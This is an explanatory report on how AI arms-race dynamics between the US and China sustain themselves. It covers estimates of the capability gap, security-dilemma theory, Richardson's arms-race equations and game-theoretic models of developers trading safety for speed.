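# Arms-race dynamics in AI: how competition sustains itself and why safety measures are read as containment

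## What is an AI arms race, and who is in it?

An AI arms race is a competition in which each side develops artificial intelligence faster partly because the other does. The term covers both weapons and the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which private companies build and sell. The main rivals are the United States and China, along with a dozen or so companies that compete within their own countries and across the Pacific.

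In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and asked the US government to keep advanced chips out of China. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

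The exchange illustrates two common claims about the race. One is that each side's gains justify the other's acceleration. The other is that a rival will read a proposal for restraint as containment, a policy of keeping it from gaining power, in this case from catching up in AI. Neither claim is obviously right. Companies might build just as fast without a foreign rival, because the products make money. And a proposal that includes chip restrictions may partly be an attempt to hold a rival back, in which case the Global Times did not misread it.

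### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one in August 2025, but newer models had passed it by the end of that year. Pacing, which Amodei proposed, means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. It is one kind of safety measure, which in this report means any step meant to lower the risk from AI, including testing, safeguards, and limits on speed or computing power.

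Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, above all those of the American company Nvidia. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

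A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone can download it, modify it and run it on their own machines. Most of the top American companies keep the file private and sell access to the model instead. Many Chinese companies publish theirs, and as Chan noted, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

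Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The dispute is about companies that do this with a rival's model without permission. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese labs had made about 16 million such question-and-answer exchanges, roughly 13 million of them by the company MiniMax. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" extraction. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It is uncertain how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress puts the benefit at about six and a half months of progress, on evidence that ChinaTalk calls scarce. Chan thinks that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made real innovations of their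 own.

Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced chips used for AI and the machines that make them. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on Nvidia chips with specifications reduced to comply with the controls. American officials took R1 as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while China's official news agency took it as evidence that the blockade had failed. Liu and Widder (2026) compare these interpretations in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

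### Three competitions under one word

Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. In the United States the main competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China they are large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Much of this competition has nothing to do with geopolitics, because OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for the same customers even if China had no AI industry. The Chinese firms earn little and are in a price war with one another in a market with more than 1,100 language models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make.

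The contest for talent is also lopsided, in favor of the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019; 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do.

States compete for an economic and technological lead, which involves more than having the best model. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's AI Index, the United States has 50 notable models to China's 30, and $285.9 billion in private investment. China leads in research publications and robots. Chips are a separate area of competition. According to Chan, Chinese-made AI chips took 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023.

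Armed forces compete for AI weapons and for AI that helps them find targets, plan and decide. The term "arms race" applies literally only to this competition. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in October 2021 that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is old, but Alibaba alone plans to spend more than ten times as much per year.

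These competitions overlap because the same chips, and often the same models, serve all of them. Arguments made about one are therefore easy to reuse in another. A company that asks its government to restrict a foreign competitor on security grounds may be sincere and also stand to gain customers. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point about Amodei's essay, noting that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

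People in Washington similarly cite evidence that China is "winning" as a reason why an American slowdown would be dangerous. They point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But most of that power goes to industry, and cheap electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. Qian examines talent, electricity and data this way and concludes that none would matter much during a slowdown.

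### A race without a finish line

Unlike a sporting race, an arms race has no agreed finish line that ends the contest. Each side's success depends on its position relative to its rivals, so even the leader has to keep advancing to stay ahead.

Some people expect the AI race to end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. They think whoever builds it first may be impossible to catch. If they are right, the last months before AGI matter enormously. But the rivals have no shared test for AGI, and according to Chan, Chinese policymakers are not even aiming for it. In his account, they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and see themselves as running "several different AI races". However, some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI, which complicates this account.

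Without a finish line, it is unclear when a country could slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should widen its lead first and would then feel comfortable slowing down. None had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Amodei does not specify a size in his essay either, calling only for a lead "as large as possible". If no lead is ever enough, the time to slow down never comes. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, openly drew that conclusion when he put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". His remark is a plain form of the race argument, the claim that a country should reject a restraint because a rival would gain from it.

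Liu and Widder go further and argue that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek after R1. In their account, officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then point to the resulting data centres and chip rules as proof that the race exists. Their warning about the word "race" is fair. Still, several groups have measured the gap between the two countries' models.

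### How large the gap is

American companies lead, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the measure. Estimates vary so widely that a politician can find one to support almost any argument.

The smallest estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come from comparing scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, later found a gap of about 3 percent on a single benchmark, LiveBench, down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, described this gap as the lowest on record. Artificial Analysis,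 a company that combines many benchmarks into one score, found a much larger gap of 28 percent late in the year, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Others measure the gap by how many months ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and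 difficulties together from the test results, then compares the best American and Chinese models by release date.

On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times as high. On one set of math contest problems, however, the two models scored 100 and 97 percent, both so close to the maximum that the test could not show much of a gap. On a programming test CAISI had kept private, they scored 78 and 44.

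CAISI is part of one of the two governments in the race, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and on those its model looked only about two months behind. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reached an estimate similar to CAISI's. It found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American.

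In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, less than 5 percent lower. But Epoch AI calculates that the frontier on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 7.4-point gap amounts to about six months of progress.

Months are the more useful unit for judging whether a country has room to slow down, but they have problems too. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to publish quickly, so release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to correct for this, though that is a personal estimate. On the other hand, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, a category Chinese companies lead, trailed the best closed models by only four months on average from January 2026.

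The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that visitors see. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results of joint British and American government testing. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a set of 41 software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

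A lag of six to eight months is therefore a reasonable summary for general capability in 2026, though the true figure could be well above or below that range. The summary may already be out of date, since Tom's Hardware reports that tighter rules on renting chips in Asia and new defences against distillation could push the lag to nine months.

### What each government says it wants

The American government says it wants to win the race. Its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls to slow development, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

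Chinese leaders talk more about governance and access. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, built among the countries of the Global South, and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) also describes an essay in which a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Chinese government is plainly racing in chips, though. Its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the export controls, according to Chan, who compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

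Public statements are weak evidence of what a government will do, and contrasting a country that wants to win with one that wants to cooperate is too generous to Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News after the September exchange, gave a better description of both governments, saying that each wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

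## How does one side's gain become the other's reason to accelerate?

If Lee is right, each government mainly wants to keep the other from gaining a chokepoint over it. Both could achieve this without racing if each were sure the other wanted nothing more. Neither can be sure, and political scientists have long argued that this uncertainty alone can start a race between two sides that would rather avoid one.

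### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to be safer make the other less safe, so the other responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. He reasoned that groups with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives everyone new reason to worry.

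In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why the dilemma is worse in some periods than in others. Bars on a home's windows alarm only burglars, but states have few measures like that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary objected that it could only be meant for attack. Jervis calls this objection half correct, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain but the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy was.

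Jervis compares two games. In the stag hunt, hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, while a hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Every hunter's first choice is for everyone to cooperate, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side's first choice is to cheat while the other cooperates, and in a single round each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Much of the argument about AI depends on which of these games the United States and China are playing.

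Jervis thinks the strongest pressure in both games comes from the fear of being exploited, that is, of cooperating when the other side does not. A state that could not survive being cheated has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger, while one that could survive it can wait and see. American officials had this debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a while. The programme's advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People now make almost the same argument about China and AGI.

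### Jervis's two conditions, applied to AI

According to Jervis, the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Glaser (1997) points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that these conditions vary over time and place, even though the lack of a world government is constant. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and all preparations look alike. A state that wants only safety then has to buy the same weapons as a conqueror, and may have reason to strike first. In the best case, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and others can learn something about its intentions from its choice of purely defensive measures.

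AI could give attackers an enormous advantage. Some people expect the first country with AGI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to take control of all the others. If they are right, a country that comes second could lose its sovereignty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects more specific worries. AI might help attackers design biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

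In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. He argues that a defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks, and that an attacker could never test a disarming strike before relying on it. The point about testing seems especially strong, since a leader would be risking the country on an untried attack. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken belief that AI favors the attacker can still create a security dilemma.

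AI does badly on Jervis's other condition. A model that can find software flaws for a company to fix can also find flaws for an attacker to exploit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so similar and intertwined that inspectors could not check one without seeing secrets about the other. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant and learn little about the country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors who examined a general-purpose model might learn about much of a country's industry and armed forces. Militaries can also convert civilian AI quickly. Vaynman and Volpe think adapting a civilian drone network for battlefield use could take hours instead of months.

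However, this condition is partly a matter of choice. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, so that anyone could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could similarly run military AI on separate networks with distinct hardware.

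Rivals also have trouble judging how capable each other's AI is. As Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. Public estimates of the American lead vary widely. A cautious planner who is unsure of the other side's capability will tend to prepare for the high estimate.

Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger, and concludes that a faster race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which states are guessing about each other. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the faster race also being more transparent. That is doubtful, since a country that thinks a few months' lead could decide its future has a strong reason to hide what it is doing.

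Some scholars give these conditions much less weight than Jervis did. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always leads them to compete. If so, making AI easier to inspect would not end the competition, but it could still affect its intensity, which can vary enormously even between rivals who are certain to compete.

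### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let *x* be one side's effort and *y* the other's, measured for example in yearly spending on frontier AI. In the simplest version, where the two sides behave alike:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side is how fast each side's effort is changing. The letter *k* stands for reaction, or how strongly a side responds to its rival's effort. The letter *a* stands for cost and fatigue. The more a side is already doing, the harder it is to do more, because money, chips and political patience run short. The letter *g* stands for the motives a side would have even without a rival, which for AI include profit, prestige and the hope of curing diseases.

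Effort stops changing when both left-hand sides equal zero. Since the sides are alike, *x* equals *y* at that point, and solving for it gives *x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*). This only works if *a* is larger than *k*. With *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 2, the outcome depends on reaction as follows:

| Reaction (*k*) | Cost minus reaction (*a* − *k*) | Where each side's effort settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 |
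| 0.45 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | nowhere: it grows without limit |

If neither side reacted to the other, each would still make an effort of 4. Raising *k*, the strength of that reaction, from 0.3 to 0.45 quadruples each side's effort from 10 to 40, although neither side's own motives have changed. At 0.6, each side's response to the other outweighs the costs that hold it back. If both start from zero, each side's effort passes 34 after ten periods and 2,900 after fifty. A shortage of chips, electricity or money would eventually stop this growth.

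A race is therefore self-sustaining in the strict sense only when reaction outweighs cost. Below that threshold, effort would fall to zero unless the two sides had motives independent of the rivalry, such as profit. But reaction can still multiply the effect of those motives many times. At *k* = 0.45, 36 of the 40 units of effort would disappear if the sides stopped reacting to each other. So the rivalry could account for most of what AI companies do even if they would still build without a foreign rival.

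The model also suggests that a runaway race depends on how both sides react. Suppose one side reacts strongly, with *k* = 0.9, and the other barely reacts, with *k* = 0.1. Effort grows without limit only if the product of the two reaction terms exceeds the product of the two cost terms. Here the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so effort settles at 17.5 for the first side and 7.5 for the second. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are mostly pursuing their own goals, the United States could be reacting strongly to China without a runaway race.

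Reaction can also lower effort. If both sides are at 40 and one halves its own motives, from 2 to 1, its effort falls to about 29.5. Its rival's effort falls to about 30.5, even though the rival's own motives haven't changed. People who think action-reaction is strong therefore have good reason to favour restraint, even by one side alone.

These equations simplify by assuming that each side can see what the other is doing and that neither plans ahead. They also treat cost as fixed, whereas in AI a better model may bring in the revenue to build the next one, which would make *a* smaller as the race goes on. Most importantly, they assume that a rival who speeds up when the other side speeds up will also slow down when it slows down, and many supporters of racing reject this assumption.

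### Two accounts of the rival

In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each one's attempts to protect itself frighten the other. Firmness makes things worse because the rival takes it as proof of hostile intentions. In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than safety, sees restraint as weakness, and presses on until someone stops it. The usual examples are the run-up to the First World War for the spiral model and Hitler in the 1930s for the deterrence model.

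In Richardson's terms, the spiral model describes a rival that has modest motives of its own but reacts strongly to the other side. The deterrence model describes a rival that has strong motives of its own and either doesn't react to the other side or reacts negatively, speeding up when the other side eases off.

The two models imply opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one can do great damage. If China is mostly responding to American effort, American acceleration creates the threat it is meant to guard against. But a pause would give China the lead if it intends to dominate whatever Americans do. Both models can be partly right, since a government can be both frightened and ambitious.

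### The case for racing

The strongest case for racing starts from the possibility that AGI is only years away. A country that controlled it while its rivals did not could automate research, outgrow them and then overpower them, and they might never get a chance to catch up. China has its own reasons to build advanced AI, so an American pause would not stop it and would only change who gets there first. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one for Americans, and arguably for everyone who would rather not live under an authoritarian superpower.

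Supporters add that racing need not compromise safety. They argue that researchers learn to make powerful systems safe largely by studying them, so slowing AI development also slows safety research. A country that is far ahead can also stop to fix a dangerous problem, which a country with a rival close behind may feel unable to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this last argument in 2024, writing that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and give up part of it for safety if necessary.

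*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how widely people hold versions of this view. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI in a published essay. In its action plan, the US government calls winning "imperative".

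Amodei now wants frontier AI development to slow down while the United States keeps its lead, which is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety. But Sacks gave the size of the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. The case for racing is much stronger when it comes with a commitment to use the lead for a purpose such as safety.

### What the critics reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of these assumptions but argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for the winner. They present the choice as a table of payoffs, where a higher number means a better outcome for that country, and change the numbers as their argument proceeds. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

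| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it assumes | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less than it assumes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is possible and valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0).

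The payoff for a mutual race drops to 1 because of five dangers, including loss of control of AI systems, misuse by whoever controls them, and a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Better techniques for making AI do what its developers intend would address the loss of control, but not a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the claim that faster development helps safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Much safety research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop, which are of little use to a developer who feels unable to stop.

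The payoff for racing alone drops to 3 because a lead might not bring domination. A country with very advanced AI could perhaps dominate one with today's AI, but not one that is only slightly behind. Large leads are also hard to keep. AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while protecting a model from the most determined state hackers takes level five. A rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre. Some people think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, would produce a lead too large for any of this to matter. But progress that fast would also make it more likely that no country stayed in control.

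At this stage Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is better whatever the rival does. This is true only in a narrow sense, because in the third row of the table racing is exactly as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and still better if the rival races. A country that was even slightly unsure that its rival would hold back would race. The argument therefore depends on the final step, in which the payoff for holding back together rises to 5 because countries can agree on safety rules, check that others comply and punish those who do not. This turns the game into a stag hunt, where holding back is the better choice if the rival does the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the numbers literally, but if we did, a country should hold back if it thought the chance of its rival holding back was above one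 in three.

They do not estimate how likely such cooperation is, though they point out that the superpowers managed some during the Cold War. They also decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. Many supporters of racing believe this is the actual situation, so to some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Their disagreement is about how much the rival's choice depends on one's own, that is, how large *k* is.

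Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race to AGI could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their main evidence is that no real race had begun when they wrote. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. This evidence is reasonable but less comforting than it sounds. American companies are spending enormous sums, and China is trying to get around the export controls. The spending is private and China's effort concerns chips, not AGI, but a nervous rival could easily mistake either one for a race.

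Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, reply to Aschenbrenner. They argue that the United States could lose a race, that the race could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of the technology whoever wins. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would do nothing while the United States built a decisive weapon, and would then accept American terms or lose a war with an acceptable level of harm. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration, and note that a monopoly on such powerful AI could also help a dictator at home.

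That last assumption is probably the weakest point in the case for racing, because the people Qian asked could not say when a lead would be large enough. But falling behind could still be dangerous, even though Aschenbrenner's plan has gaps.

The warning about war is harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge two reasons to doubt it: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily risky. They still think a government might take the risk if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. This fear is in some tension with the argument that AI will probably not bring domination, and the two are consistent only if leaders overestimate what AI can do. Mueller concludes that a country in the lead should avoid overselling the military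 potential of AGI, although AI companies have a commercial interest in overselling it.

### What evidence would tell the models apart

The spiral and deterrence models both predict that a rival will speed up when the other side does, whether from fear or ambition, so seeing this happen tells us almost nothing about which model is right. The most informative evidence would come from a case where one side slowed down visibly, and by enough to matter. The spiral model predicts that the rival would slow down too, while the deterrence model predicts that it would keep its pace or speed up to take advantage.

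Even this test is complicated by commercial demand, because a company with eager customers would carry on whatever its foreign rivals did, and from the outside it would look like an ambitious rival. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at where the effort goes. Spending on products that sell suggests a profit motive, while spending on secret military uses with no market suggests fear or ambition. Measures that only protect, such as backup data centres, suggest a wish for safety. The most important projects often fit all of these explanations. A Chinese chip industry, for example, would free China from American pressure, make money for Chinese companies and help China overtake the United States.

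A short pause would also be a weak test of the deterrence model. Mueller observes that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. A rival might need to see years of restraint before it responded, so if it did not respond within a few weeks, that would not show that the model was right.

A country can also test its rival's intentions by offering mutual limits. A rival that wants safety should accept them, while one that wants to dominate should refuse, stall or cheat. But a refusal is ambiguous if inspections would expose military secrets, because even a peaceful government would object to that. Acceptance is more informative, especially if the limits would set back a country that planned to break out of them. Even a country that correctly judges its rival to be peaceful today still has reason to worry, because, as Jervis notes, leaders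 cannot bind their successors.

Internal planning documents would be better evidence than speeches, since officials and companies often have something to gain from talking about a rival. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memo compares what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, but never mentions the possibility that neither would. It says that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but still recommends building.

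## When does competition make developers cut safety?

The British planners expected a railway race to waste money. An AI race could do more harm, because a developer can often go faster by doing less to make its systems safe. Testing delays a release, and chips used for safety experiments are unavailable for training the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the payoff for a mutual race to reflect dangers like these. Other researchers have tried to work out how much safety competing developers would give up, based on what each one wants and knows about the others.

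Models of AI races suggest that competition is most dangerous when skipping precautions gives a developer a good chance of winning and the rivals would hate to lose to each other. But holding back can be in developers' own interest if a disaster would ruin them too and they can see what their rivals are doing. The evidence from experiments with people is more limited, and some of it fits the models poorly.

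### Trading safety for a chance to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

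A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so a larger μ means that capability matters more relative to risk-taking. When μ is 0.5, even the worst team can beat the best one by dropping its precautions, but when μ is 10, doing so rarely changes who wins.

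Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They first consider the case where teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was roughly the situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because either AI would work with probability *s* and the team values a rival's success at *e* less than its own. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

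*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Below 1, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises, and as capability matters less.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The most capable team still wins, so the winner can be very dangerous only if every team is weak.

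If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to that level to keep its lead. The leader can be completely safe when the gap is large, but takes almost no precautions when a rival is close behind.

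The table applies the formulas to a few examples.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. A team that knows the race is close has a stronger reason to cut safety than one that can't tell. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the third row.

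The formula for the leader, Δ/*e*, resembles Aschenbrenner's argument for a "healthy lead" in that a larger lead allows more safety. It also shows that a country needs a larger lead to maintain the same level of safety when the rivalry is more bitter. But teams in this model get their lead by luck, so the formula leaves out what a country sacrifices when it has to race for one.

The result about information depends on each team choosing its safety level once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's progress to decide whether to gamble, but not to reward restraint or punish cheating. The model also assumes that the first AI settles everything and that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Since 2013, CAISI and others have started publishing estimates of who is ahead and by how much, which moves the real race closer to the model's public-information case. Whether this makes the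 race more dangerous depends on what else rivals can do with the estimates, such as rewarding restraint or punishing cheating.

### When rivals can answer each other

AI companies choose their safety level repeatedly, since they release models every few months and can change pace when a competitor does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at every moment. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed.

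There is no risk while neither firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. Once the leader passes that threshold, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time), which tends to rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both do better when they advance together.

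In this model, pacing means moving at speed *g*, as fast as safety allows. Racing adds 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time. If both firms pace, each gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth. If one firm slows down while the other keeps racing, it gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because it loses the benefit of its own extra progress but still suffers from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcomes fall into three regions, depending on how these two amounts compare with an "effective" hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as attractive as the real, rising one does.

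| Hazard from racing | Example with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Where the firms can end up |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two amounts | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing; permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium |

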